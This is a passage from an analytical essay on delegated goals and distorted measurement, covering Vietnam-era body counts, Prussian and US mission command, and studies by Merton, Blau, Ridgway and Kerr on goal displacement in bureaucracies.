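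At a symposium in June 1966, Major Robert Osborn, who had served in a northern province, proposed another measure of success: whether villagers warned soldiers about mines on the road, regardless of who occupied the ground. The former army adviser John Paul Vann told the same meeting that Americans on short tours looked for factors that would reflect their own contributions, although the attitudes they were trying to change had formed over decades. An army study in March 1966 had concluded that the war had to be won in the villages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting its circulation to people who needed to know.

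The Marines, who covered the north of the country, put small units into villages to live and work with the local militia. Their General Victor Krulak argued that signs of progress from this approach were harder to quantify than kills but meant more. Westmoreland replied that it would need too many troops to apply everywhere and would leave the enemy's regular units free to strike. His objection was reasonable, since the village units suffered very high casualties and in some provinces the regulars really were the main danger. But MACV was also focusing on the problem where it could most easily show progress. In June 1966 it reported that search-and-destroy operations, which hunted enemy units, dominated allied activity; the secure population grew by 0.1 per cent that month.

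### Operation Speedy Express

In Operation Speedy Express, from 1 December 1968 to 31 May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division sent large numbers of small patrols into the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region south of Saigon, to find and kill Viet Cong. Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division for most of that time. The division reported 10,899 enemy killed and 2,579 captured, for the loss of 242 Americans. No other division in Vietnam had matched that kill ratio of more than forty to one.

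In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. Some of the explanations from MACV, the US command in Vietnam, are plausible. Many of the kills happened at night or came from aircraft, a man could drop his rifle into a canal, and troops moving quickly had little time to search. The division's report added that many guerrillas carried no weapons, but if so, it is harder to see how soldiers knew they were guerrillas. A later internal report for the Defense Department put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. Casualties can include the wounded, so we cannot simply subtract this figure from the body count, but it makes a large share of the count doubtful.

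The pressure inside the division was unusually strong. Infantry commanders had to carry cards showing their monthly body counts. One company commander's radio operator said he didn't need a watch because someone radioed every fifteen minutes to ask for the count. Commanders threatened to leave units in the field until they had killed enough. Ewell also had his staff chart each day's "contacts" with the enemy and how many had succeeded. A contact counted as a success if the unit killed or wounded someone or picked up supplies an enemy had dropped.

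Ewell's approach had some justification. General Creighton Abrams, who had replaced Westmoreland in 1968, had to keep American casualties down, and a favourable ratio of enemy to American losses was one way to do it. Ewell also used MACV's reports on individual hamlets to plan where to send his men, and believed that maximum military pressure helped pacification more than anything else.

The officials responsible for pacification disagreed. Vann, by then the senior American pacification adviser in the delta, thought the division alienated civilians and did more harm than good, and Askonas writes that its heavy-handedness undid years of work. By the end of 1969 the government controlled fewer than half of the hamlets in the delta provinces of Dinh Tuong and Kien Hoa. Across the country, about four-fifths of hamlets had one of the three grades that meant reasonable government control. The comparison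 is rough, because officials whose careers depended on the grades often nudged them upwards, and the two provinces may have been harder to govern before Ewell arrived. Still, if killing on that scale had helped pacification more than anything else could, the two provinces should not have lagged so far behind.

In April 1969, while the operation was still running, Abrams gave Ewell command of II Field Force, the army's largest combat command in Vietnam. Abrams thought the war should be measured by the security of the population, but he never revised MACV's metrics to match. An ambitious colonel could infer from Ewell's promotion to lieutenant general that high body counts still helped a career, whatever Abrams said about protecting villages.

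### What the generals said afterwards

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, reports that 64 per cent, or about 110, completed it. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress.

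Their comments were harsher. One called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes another who wrote that many commanders sent in false reports to keep their commands, and a third who shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on body-counting missions.

The survey records opinions. "Often" can mean many things, and the answers do not show how large the inflation was. The generals did not count bodies themselves but received the counts and passed them on, and by 1974 some may have been glad to blame a discredited number for a war that had gone badly. The third who didn't reply might have thought differently. But even if all of them believed the counts were accurate, about four in ten of all the generals Kinnard approached said the counts were often inflated, although the counts had often made their own records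 look better.

More junior officers had already told the army something similar. In 1970 Westmoreland, by then chief of staff, ordered the Army War College to study the professional standards of the officer corps. Officers who took part complained that commanders were preoccupied with statistical results, and described a habit of reporting whatever would look good. The study covered the whole army, so it is evidence of a wider reporting culture but not of the size of any body count.

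### The case that the count was roughly right

Askonas wrote his article to dispute a familiar story, repeated in a television documentary, that a headquarters obsessed with corpses misled itself with false numbers. MACV took in more than 180 metrics, which computers in Saigon processed day and night. Westmoreland knew how soldiers collected the body count and did not rely on it alone. Tracking enemy deaths also made sense because the enemy had large, well-equipped regular units. From what historians now know of North Vietnamese losses, Askonas thinks MACV's totals were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He argues that the largest group of counted dead came from artillery and bombing, whose results were assessed more carefully than those of a small patrol.

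*The War in Numbers* suggests that the totals may not have been too high. Units invented bodies and counted civilians, but fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or South Vietnamese soldiers could have counted their bodies. Shells and bombs killed men in places that nobody inspected, others died of disease, and comrades carried bodies away. These uncounted deaths at least roughly offset the false ones. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died by hostile action from 1965 to 1972, and Hanoi later gave its side's losses for the whole war as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing.

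Analysts at the time thought the error was larger. The Systems Analysis office's estimates of enemy killed were 29 per cent below MACV's for 1966 and 34 per cent below for 1967. The analysts could not tell how much of the gap came from double counting, lying or counting dead civilians as enemy.

The postwar evidence favours the smaller error, at least for the total, but it is weaker than it looks. Hanoi's figures are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand, cover more years and may include deaths from disease. Askonas's point about artillery is also shaky, because nobody could inspect most of the places where the shells landed, and Daddis found that MACV often accepted estimates at face value. Probably the total was about right but many of the individual reports were badly wrong.

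The claim that overcounts and undercounts cancelled out is only a limited defence of the body counts. A general comparing two divisions' commanders would still be misled if one division missed enemy dead in the highlands and the other invented them in the delta. And if the total was right because dead farmers were counted in place of enemy soldiers whom nobody found, it hid the killing of the people whom pacification was supposed to protect.

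Tracking 180 metrics does not entirely excuse headquarters either. Daddis criticises historians for claiming that the army relied on body counts alone, but he considers the abundance of metrics a failure in itself. In November 1966 MACV's commanders heard in one briefing that the Americans had fired 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and dropped 167 million leaflets. Nobody connected such figures to the war's aims. Collecting data had become an end in itself, another case of goal displacement, and that year field commanders picked out the body count, the one number that everybody understood.

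Headquarters was also less scrupulous in estimating the enemy's living strength than in counting its dead. In 1967 MACV's analysts found that they had seriously underestimated the guerrillas, the militia and the political organisers. Even their lowest defensible estimates were heading for well over 400,000, while MACV had told the press 297,000. Westmoreland blocked the increase because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. In October MACV stopped including the militia and the organisers, and the official total fell to about 236,000. At the end of January 1968, when the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across the country, MACV's records showed about 56,000 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had raised its figure for that January to 93,500. Platoon leaders who rounded up their body counts were also distorting figures,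 on a smaller scale, largely because they worried about how their superiors would react.

### What honest counting would have changed

If every unit had reported truthfully, Washington would have had better information and Ewell's division would have looked less remarkable. Comparing body counts with captured weapons offered a way to catch false reports, because weapons are harder to invent than bodies. The army had that comparison for Speedy Express but explained it away, and nobody had a reason to press the question.

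Truthful reports would not have stopped commanders from trying to raise the count, though. In 1964 American advisers began to judge the South Vietnamese navy's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The crews raised their totals with real searches, by going where boats were crowded together and they could search many quickly. This made the patrols worse at their job, because they spent less time in places where they were more likely to find Viet Cong activity.

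Early in 1966 the 1st Cavalry Division fought for six weeks on the Bong Son plain and reported 1,342 enemy killed. Its orders also included laying the groundwork for government control. But the fighting destroyed fifteen hamlets, the American and South Vietnamese commanders had no troops to spare for pacification afterwards, and the Viet Cong moved back in when the division left. Even if all 1,342 dead were soldiers, the operation had failed at part of its purpose.

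Askonas suggests that the count would have stayed useful if MACV could have collected it in complete secrecy, so that no officer knew his superiors were judging him by it. He is applying Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. Secrecy would have removed the reason to inflate the count and some of the reason to chase it. But it would probably not have turned the army towards the villages, because the count rewarded a preference the army already had. Officers who had fought in the Second World War and Korea thought that war meant destroying enemy units, and Westmoreland wanted the regulars beaten first.

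A deeper problem with the strategy was that Hanoi had considerable influence over both *R* and *L*. One army report found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of the fights with American troops. According to the Systems Analysis office, communist forces lost large numbers of men only when they decided to stand and fight, whatever the allies did. When their losses grew too heavy, they could avoid battle and rebuild, as they had after Attleboro. They were also prepared to accept far more deaths than the American military expected. Askonas thinks that misjudging this, and failing to see how well the enemy could control its losses, did much more damage than any error in the count.

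MACV did not need a body count to look for the crossover point. The enemy's strength changes by *R* − *L*, so reliable estimates of that strength would have shown directly whether it was falling. MACV reported 57,000 enemy dead in the first half of 1966, yet its estimate of enemy strength was 52,000 higher in August than in January. Some of the rise may have come from analysts adding units they had previously missed. But if the estimated rise was even roughly right, the enemy was more than replacing its losses, and correcting an inflated body count would not have changed that.

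McNamara told President Johnson that autumn that he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. The fourth objective in MACV's campaign plan for 1969 was still to inflict more losses on the enemy than it could replace.

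## Mission command: ordering a purpose instead of an action

In Vietnam, headquarters tried to steer distant units by counting what they did. An older method is to tell units the purpose of an operation and let them choose how to carry it out. English-speaking armies call this *mission command*, and it centres on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of that purpose. Mission command is the best-known deliberate attempt to solve the problem of delegated goals, and it mainly addresses one stage of delegation, the wording of the order.

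### The Prussian beginnings

Most histories of mission command, including the one in the U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), start with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, follows German scholars who start half a century later. On 16 December 1858 Prince William, the new regent, told Prussia's generals to oppose superiors who interfered too early in their subordinates' work. He argued that such interference killed the love of service, left officers unable to act alone, and kept the superiors doing the jobs they had held before promotion. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded a corps, took up the order enthusiastically. He wrote down how a general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an instruction, telling him that the king had given him his rank so that he would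 know when to disobey.

Breech-loading rifles strengthened the case for mission command. They made it too dangerous to attack in dense columns, so troops spread out, and captains and lieutenants had to make decisions that colonels had once made.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, wrote *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* (2022 edition) in 1887 and 1888. In it he called it "a delusion" to think that anyone could fix a campaign plan far ahead and carry it out exactly, because the first clash with the enemy creates a new situation. His staff did plan the railway journey to the frontier down to each unit's hour of departure and refreshment stops, because it controlled nearly everything that mattered on its own railways. Beyond the frontier the French would also be making decisions, so Moltke left the details to be settled there.

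Some generals disagreed. Wilhelm von Scherff and others whom historians call "normal tacticians" feared that companies acting on their own would never concentrate enough rifle fire in one place, and they wanted binding drills. Stahel considers this a reasonable worry. The drill regulations of 1888 supported independence, and the name *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, a task or mission, first appeared in print in the following decade. The argument continued until German officers had studied the wars in South Africa and Manchuria, and the regulations of 1906 confirmed the principle.

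### One order, written two ways

The U.S. Army defines the commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the "desired military end state", meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. It should help subordinates achieve the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders write it themselves, in no more than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The rest of the order gives each unit its task and the reason for it, but not the method.

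Suppose that a brigade will attack a town at dawn, and that an enemy reserve north of the river could reach the town over a bridge. The brigade commander sends a company to deal with it. A detailed instruction might read:

> Leave at 0200 by the east road. Occupy Hill 40 by 0430. Fire on anyone crossing the bridge. Stay until 0900.

As a task with an intent, it might read:

> The brigade takes the town this morning. Keep the enemy reserve north of the river until noon, so that we fight only the garrison. The bridge must still be standing afterwards, because we need it for our advance tomorrow.

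If the enemy heads for the bridge, both orders probably put the company on Hill 40, and the first has advantages. Anyone can check whether the captain followed it, and the brigade's artillery knows where he is. But suppose that at 0500 the reserve starts wading across a ford two kilometres upstream. A captain with the first order can ask for new instructions if he can reach anyone by radio. If he can't, he can still obey the order in full by watching an empty bridge until 0900. A captain with the second order can leave a few men on the hill, take the rest to the ford and report the change when he can.

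The last sentence of the intent matters as much as the purpose. Without it, the captain might blow up the bridge as the surest way to hold up the reserve, which would serve the stated purpose but ruin the next day's plan. An intent can still leave out something the commander cares about, but unlike a detailed instruction, it gives reasons that let the captain work out some of what is missing.

The captain cannot work out everything himself, though. If the brigade's guns are due to shell the ford at 0530 and he moves there on his own initiative, he will come under their fire. For this reason the US manual advises closer control for river crossings and air assaults, in which many units must act together within a short time, and looser control for a pursuit.

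Real orders vary in how much of their purpose they explain. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) quotes Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of a German armoured group in May 1940, demanding that its divisions cross the river Meuse: "I don't care how you do it, that's completely up to ..." This leaves the method open, but a commander who found his stretch of river too strongly defended could not have learned the purpose of the crossing from these words alone.

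Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman more guidance in April 1864, during the American Civil War. He explained that all the Union armies would work together, and asked Sherman to break up General Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. In a reply dated six days after Grant's letter, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant could therefore check before the campaign began that Sherman had understood him. This safeguard takes little effort and works for any delegation.

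### Spicheren and Steinmetz, 1870

When France declared war in July 1870, Moltke put three armies on the frontier. By early August the First Army, under the elderly General Karl von Steinmetz, had 50,000 men, and the Second Army, under Prince Friedrich Karl, had 194,000. Moltke meant to cross the river Saar on a wide front on 9 August, hold the French in place and send forces round their flanks.

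Steinmetz marched his men onto roads that Moltke had allotted to the Second Army. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he wanted the glory of attacking first and wilfully disobeyed his directives. As a result, on 6 August General von Kameke's division of the First Army was the infantry nearest the French at Saarbrücken. Kameke led it through the town and attacked the heights beyond, at Spicheren. He thought the French were leaving and he faced a rearguard, but an entire army corps was there.

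A determined French counterattack could have destroyed the division, but none came in time. Other Prussian commanders rescued the battle by marching towards the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, the same habit that had brought it on. The French withdrew that night. The Prussians had lost well over 4,000 men, more than the French, in a battle Moltke had not wanted, and the French on the Saar were now retreating before his flanking forces could surround them.

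Moltke later defended Spicheren on the ground that a tactical victory usually fits into a larger plan. He was partly responsible for the battle. By his own summary, his plan was to attack the enemy at once, wherever found, and to keep the German forces compact enough to do so with superior numbers. Kameke acted on the first aim and neglected the second. When a commander's intent contains two aims that can conflict, the subordinate has to weigh them, often with less information than the commander has.

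Steinmetz's conduct is harder to excuse. At Gravelotte on 18 August, Moltke told him to use only artillery for the time being. But Steinmetz sent infantry and then cavalry across a ravine against a strong French position, and lost thousands of men for almost no ground. The king removed him from his command the following month.

### Telling initiative from disobedience

The US manual makes initiative a duty. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, and then they act to achieve the commander's intent and report as soon as they can. They should ask first if there is time. They should consider whether the action will further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the overall operation.

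An observer can judge an officer's conduct by the same rules, asking whether the situation had really changed, whether the officer could have consulted his superior in time, whether his action served the purpose of the whole operation, and whether he reported it openly. Kameke had a fairly good case that the situation had changed, because he believed he had a fleeting chance, but his action served the whole operation badly. Steinmetz had no such excuse for taking another army's roads, because nothing had made Moltke's allocation obsolete and he could have asked Moltke.

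One of the best ways to tell initiative from insubordination is to look at how an officer behaves when his superior is about to reach him. An officer using his initiative has a reason to welcome contact, because his superior may be able to send help. The Kwantung Army's plotters instead struck early, before the envoy from Tokyo could stop them.

These tests are weak when the intent is vague. The historian Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, found that senior German commanders regularly went well beyond their orders and sometimes contradicted the purpose of those orders. Stahel adds that in the Second World War they often justified the operations they preferred as following the order "to destroy the enemy". Almost any attack fits that description. Sigg also thinks it is hard to tell whether a particular decision followed the spirit of an order or exceeded the commander's authority.

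Sigg found little independence among junior officers, the group that admirers of the German army most often praise for it. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at 5 per cent. Radio had improved and commanders led from near the front, so their subordinates seldom needed to act alone. The finding is limited because it rests on three divisions that were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, and a defence offers fewer openings for initiative than an advance. Still, it suggests that generals had the most independence, even though their mistakes could do the most harm.

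Success also distorts how people judge such decisions. If the French had counterattacked at Spicheren, Kameke's decision would look reckless, even though he would have made it with the same information. If an army forgives every unauthorised attack that succeeds, its officers learn to gamble.

### What the method presupposes

Mission command deliberately weakens detection and punishment, the two restraints in Feaver's model of obedience. The superior accepts that he will not see much of what happens and promises not to punish honest mistakes, so he relies on the officer to want roughly what he wants. A well-written statement of intent would not have restrained Ishiwara, the chief planner in Manchuria, and more freedom would have made it easier for him to pursue his own goals.

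Armies therefore have to do most of the work of mission command before anyone issues an order. The Prussian army selected officer candidates for qualities such as boldness, energy and a sense of responsibility. It also tried to stamp out hazing in its cadet schools, as part of training officers to think for themselves. Officers with common training will picture roughly the same thing when they read the same sentence. According to the U.S. Army, trust grows out of shared experience, and there are few shortcuts to it.

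Officers also need to know that an honest error will not end their careers. American field regulations of 1941 warned that inaction and missed opportunities would bring more severe censure than an error of judgement. The 2019 manual asks commanders to stand behind good-faith mistakes in training, where mistakes do less harm than in combat and the commander can learn whose judgement to rely on.

Finally, the superior has to know what he wants and state it briefly. This is easier when the aim is to take a bridge than to make a province safe, and the manual concedes that the purpose of operations short of large-scale combat may be harder to define. Many American officers in Vietnam needed a description of a secure district but received a demand for a higher body count.

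### Why armies preach it more than they practise it

Before the 2019 revision, General Stephen Townsend, head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" (U.S. Army, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*). The term was confusing partly because the army had been using it for a philosophy, a system and a staff function all at once. The charge of insincerity was more serious, and research at the Army War College gives it considerable support.

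Wong (2002), in *Stifled Innovation?*, drew on work by War College students who had added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company in one year. After subtracting 109 days for weekends, holidays and similar days, they found that a company had 256 days available, but the required training took 297. Only 43 of those days were for training unrelated to the unit's mission, such as briefings on health benefits. The other 254 were for mission-related tasks, so even if the army had abolished all the unrelated training, a company commander would have had only two days a year to plan for himself. Some of the tasks may overlap in practice, which would free more time, but the total is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion that commanders had little time to plan for themselves.

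Headquarters also increasingly dictated how companies should train. One company commander told the researchers, "They're giving me the egg and telling me how to suck it." Such an officer gets little practice turning a purpose into a plan, though the army will expect him to do it in combat.

With 297 days of requirements, commanders had to leave something out, and usually they could not report the omission. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) examines what they did instead. Wong and Gerras, both retired army officers, held discussions with scores of serving officers, from captains at training bases to Pentagon staff and former brigade commanders. They also cite a 2012 inspection which found that companies could not complete all the mandatory tasks of the army's deployment cycle at any of 16 locations.

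Most discussions began with firm denials. After about twenty minutes the officers would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then give examples. In one unit, the cleverest member of a nine-man squad would take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. One headquarters covered its quarterly training on sexual assault by having platoons gather round the radio and telling them not to touch girls. Another unit reported for months that 90 per cent of its vehicles were ready, although the captain who gave the figure believed they would all break down if anyone tried to move them. Staff officers in the Pentagon knew that much of the data was wrong, and some had sent in such data themselves.

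In mission command, a subordinate decides that an order does not fit his situation, does something better and reports it. These officers did the first two but concealed what they had done. They even described it in the doctrine's vocabulary, as having "met the intent" or accepted "prudent risk". One captain in a combat zone altered a report on how far a lieutenant had been standing from a bomb, because an accurate figure might have led to the lieutenant's evacuation and left a platoon without a leader. He may have been right that the platoon needed the lieutenant. But by falsifying the report he hid a possible brain injury from the people whose job was to assess it, and his superiors could not weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the platoon without a leader.

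Wong and Gerras chose the quotations and did not measure how often officers lied, so their claim that US Army officers lie in the routine performance of their duties is broader than their evidence can prove. But the officers had little reason to invent stories that embarrassed them, and officers at every rank sampled in the War College's 1970 study, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, had already made the same complaint.

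They recommend that the army admit the problem and issue fewer requirements, and that senior leaders accept a truthful report of 85 per cent. Accepting such reports would restore the tolerance of honest error that mission command depends on. It is also the hardest of the three remedies, because each headquarters believes in its own requirement, and a general who drops one will get the blame if something then goes wrong.

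In his history, Stahel finds no golden age in which the German army practised what its regulations described. This casts doubt on the comparison made by critics who see the trouble as a failure to catch up with Germany. One such essay, *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, on the military site The Strategy Bridge, puts the US Army "about one hundred years behind" in adopting this command culture.

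### Mission command in 2025 and 2026

*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, 2025) repeats the seven principles in the 2019 manual: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. It describes an imagined infantry company in 2028 whose captain receives live data from drones and satellites while software suggests where to engage the enemy. It argues that the army will fall short of its plans unless leaders learn how such systems arrive at their recommendations.

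Better data could help the captain exercise judgement, but it could equally help his brigade commander make the decisions for him. German officers had a similar argument about radio between the world wars, and the evidence from Sigg's divisions suggests that closer contact did reduce independence at the lower levels.

An enemy may make detailed control impossible by cutting communications. The US Army's communications are "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", according to *How the Army Fights*, a 46-page guide to large-scale war that it issued in October 2026 (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary*, 2026). A doctrine note from earlier that year addressed the danger that surveillance and long-range weapons pose to large command posts, and set out how to replace them with scattered smaller ones (introduced in DVIDS, *ADN 1-26 Evolving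 the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes*, 2026). Subordinates need a clear statement of intent more when they may lose touch with a headquarters that keeps moving.

The same guide also calls for tighter coordination. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) describes the guide's shift from platoons and squads to manoeuvre by whole divisions and brigades, and gives an example in which forces strike an enemy command post, jam its backup radios and fire artillery at a radar at the same time. By the 2019 manual's reasoning, such operations need more central control. A captain who loses his communications link during one will have to decide whether a change he sees justifies departing from the timetable, which he can no longer check.

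## Performance statistics in an American employment office

Under mission command, officers are expected to depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose. Most civilian offices expect their staff to follow the rules, for good reasons. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how those reasons can lead an honest official to lose sight of what the office is for. Later that decade his student Peter Blau studied a state employment agency whose staff did not object to its purpose but sometimes worked against it because of how the agency counted their work.

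### How a rule becomes an end

Merton's essay, which also appears in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), starts with the advantages of bureaucracy. Fixed rules make officials predictable, so people who dislike each other can still work together. The rules also protect subordinates from a superior's whims, because they bind the superior too.

An office gets these advantages only if its staff follow the rules reliably, even when a rule looks pointless. Merton argued that such discipline holds only when officials feel strongly about their duties and the limits of their authority. Organisations therefore cultivate more of this feeling than they need, much as an engineer makes a bridge's supports stronger than the expected load requires. Officials then transfer the feeling from the aims of the office to the details of its procedures, and following the rules, originally a means, becomes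 an end in itself. Merton called this the displacement of goals. It does little harm in ordinary cases, where following the rule serves its purpose, but it does harm in cases the rule-makers did not foresee, because officials apply the rule anyway.

His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship in 1927, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that his trip to the Antarctic had broken his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship, with an American expedition, to a region that Americans claimed.

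Merton's example is weaker than he made it sound. The bureau explained that treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, and a naturalisation office arguably should not settle who owns part of Antarctica. The letter of refusal also reveals little about the official's motives, since he could have written it out of reverence for the residence rule or because he thought the rule absurd but feared for his pension.

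Merton recognized that pensions, promotion by seniority and salaries that rise each year reward officials for conforming, and he thought they also made officials timid. But he considered it "much too facile" to attribute bureaucratic resistance to self-interest, because officials also take pride in their craft and identify with their way of life. His account therefore includes two explanations, that what officials care about changes and that they respond to what the office rewards, but he had no evidence that could distinguish between them.

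### Blau's interviewers

Blau's 1952 doctoral thesis, which became the 1955 book *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, compared two government agencies. He watched officials at work, interviewed them and studied their records. One was a state employment agency, where interviewers tried to match the unemployed people who came in with job openings that employers had phoned in. A Russell Sage Foundation study of record-keeping in such offices had described their purpose as "connecting work and worker appropriately". It also called the quality of an agency's records a fair measure of how efficiently it was run.

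At first the agency judged interviewers by how many interviews they held. The interviewers held many quick interviews and found jobs for few of the people they saw. Suppose an interviewer works eight hours a day. If she spends ten minutes on each applicant, she can see 48 people, and perhaps one in twenty gets a job, which makes an average of 2.4 placements a day. If she spends an hour on each and looks carefully for a suitable opening, she sees only eight people but might place four of them.

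The agency replaced the single count with a set of indices covering interviews, referrals to employers, placements, and the ratios between them. This dealt with the hurried interviews, since an interviewer who rushed would now have a poor ratio of placements to interviews. Blau did not regard the new statistics as a failure, because they gave interviewers a reason to work at finding people jobs.

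The statistics also gave interviewers a reason to keep openings to themselves. An interviewer who took an employer's call was supposed to share the opening with colleagues, whose applicants might suit it better. But each placement counted toward the record of the interviewer who made it, so some interviewers hid the job slips to save the openings for their own applicants.

A simple calculation shows why interviewers were tempted to hide job openings from one another. Suppose two interviewers each receive a slip for one opening in the morning and see ten applicants during the day, and each applicant has a one-in-ten chance of suiting a given opening. An interviewer who hides her slip fills the job with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If she shares it, twenty applicants are considered for the job and the probability rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. But her colleague makes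 half of those placements on average, so she can expect credit for only 0.44 placements from that opening, compared with 0.65 if she hides it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each interviewer does better by hiding her slip whatever the other does, yet each can expect 0.65 placements that day if both hide and 0.88 if both share.

*Co-operation and competition in a bureaucracy* (Blau, 1954) describes two sections of the same department whose results fit this arithmetic. Interviewers in one section competed for placements and often hid openings, while those in the other mostly shared them. The cooperative section filled a larger share of the openings it received, but within the competitive section, the interviewers who competed hardest tended to make more placements than their colleagues. Because the statistics recorded individuals, they made the interviewers who hid openings look like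 the best workers in their section, even though that section did worse than the other.

Blau traced the difference partly to supervision, since the competitive section's supervisor relied more heavily on the figures when rating staff. He also thought that the cooperative interviewers felt more secure in their jobs and shared a professional view of how to treat applicants. Any of these could have produced the result, and two small groups are too few to tell which mattered most. The cooperative section's success in filling openings may even have encouraged its cooperation, by giving interviewers less reason to worry about their figures. The indices did not make hoarding inevitable, because both sections worked under them.

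The agency could have credited placements to the section as a whole. This would have encouraged interviewers to share openings, but a lazy interviewer could have relied on the others' placements, and the two sections would have had a reason to hide openings from each other.

Even a section's total placements would have been an imperfect measure of how well the agency served its purpose. *Goal displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) points out that governments often judge public agencies by outputs, such as inspections carried out or cases solved, because the effect on society is much harder to measure. A placement is such an output. It counts the same whether the job lasts a week or a career, and whether or not the applicant would have found it without help.

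### One measure, several, or a weighted score

In *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956), the management scholar V. F. Ridgway collected cases like the employment office's and asked whether better-designed measures could prevent them. Martin, an accounting professor, summarises several of the paper's cases that involve a single measure. Investigators in a law-enforcement agency had to close eight cases a month, so towards the end of each month they picked quick, easy ones and left urgent, difficult ones waiting. Factory managers with a production quota did the same with easy orders. Others trying to set monthly production records put off repairs, which raised output that month but lowered it in later ones.

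The obvious repair is to measure more things. Peter Drucker, the management writer, had recommended in 1954 that businesses keep track of eight areas at once, from profitability to the attitudes of workers. Ridgway's objection was that a manager with eight figures still has to decide whether a gain in one is worth a loss in another, and the figures do not contain the answer. A manager under pressure can improve whichever figure the boss is asking about and let another slip. (The multitask model in economics makes this trade-off exact.)

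A composite measure multiplies each figure by a weight and adds up the results, so that the organisation decides on the trade-offs instead of the manager. If the employment agency had awarded one point for an interview and *w* points for a placement, the hurried interviewer in the example above would have earned 48 + 2.4*w* points a day and the careful one 8 + 4*w*. The careful interviewer would have scored higher only if *w* was more than 25. An agency that gave five points for a placement might think it was strongly encouraging placements, but the hurried interviewer would score 60 and the careful one 28. With a weight of 30, the careful interviewer would score higher, but an interviewer would also gain by avoiding applicants who were hard to place.

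Ridgway found that composite scores had side effects too. The US Air Force's use of one to rate its crews produced tension, low morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Composite scoring did not prevent the kind of hostility that Blau saw between competing interviewers, and may have made it worse by giving every crew a single number to compare with the others'.

| Type of measure | What it repairs | What it newly distorts |
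|---|---|---|
| Single count | It replaces a superior's impression with something anyone can check. | People neglect whatever the count leaves out. |
| Several separate measures | Neglected parts of the job become visible. | People have to guess the trade-offs, and can shift effort from one figure to another. |
| Weighted composite | The organisation states the trade-offs itself. | People exploit mistakes in the weights, and a single ranking can set them against each other. |

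Some of the three options in the table are better than others. Blau's agency placed people better with several indices than with the interview count, and *Measuring general managers' performances*, a review of how companies assess those managers, came to a similar conclusion. It compares stock-market measures, accounting measures and combinations of them. All of them fail at least one of its criteria, but some suit particular situations better than others. A designer therefore has to ask which distortion the organisation can best tolerate, and that depends on the work. Hoarding does much more harm in an office that depends on sharing openings than in one where people work alone.

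### Kerr and the folly of rewarding A

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr gave this kind of failure its best-known name in an article called *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. His examples came from many fields. Universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Orphanage directors hope to place children in good homes, but their budgets and prestige may depend on how many children live in the orphanage.

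Kerr also compared American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War most soldiers went home when the war was won, so they had a personal reason to help win it. In Vietnam soldiers went home at the end of a fixed tour, however the war was going, so their personal interest was to stay alive until then. Kerr thought this partly explained why soldiers avoided combat more in Vietnam. The two wars differed in many other respects, including public support, so the comparison illustrates his argument but does not prove it.

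Kerr's agents know what the organisation hopes for, but it rewards them for doing something else. The remedy is therefore to find out what the organisation actually rewards and change it. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later writers on accounting for narrowing this advice to pay plans, as if measuring and paying for the right thing were enough to get it. It argues that companies have other ways of influencing behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) goes further, objecting that placing all the complexity and goodness in the organisation demands the impossible of it and demeans the people who work there.

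The cooperative section in Blau's agency partly supports both critics. On paper, its members had the same incentive to hoard, and a shared idea of how to do the job seems to have kept most of them from doing so. But their supervisor had also weakened the incentive, as Kerr would have advised.

### Is surrogation a change of goal, or a response to pay?

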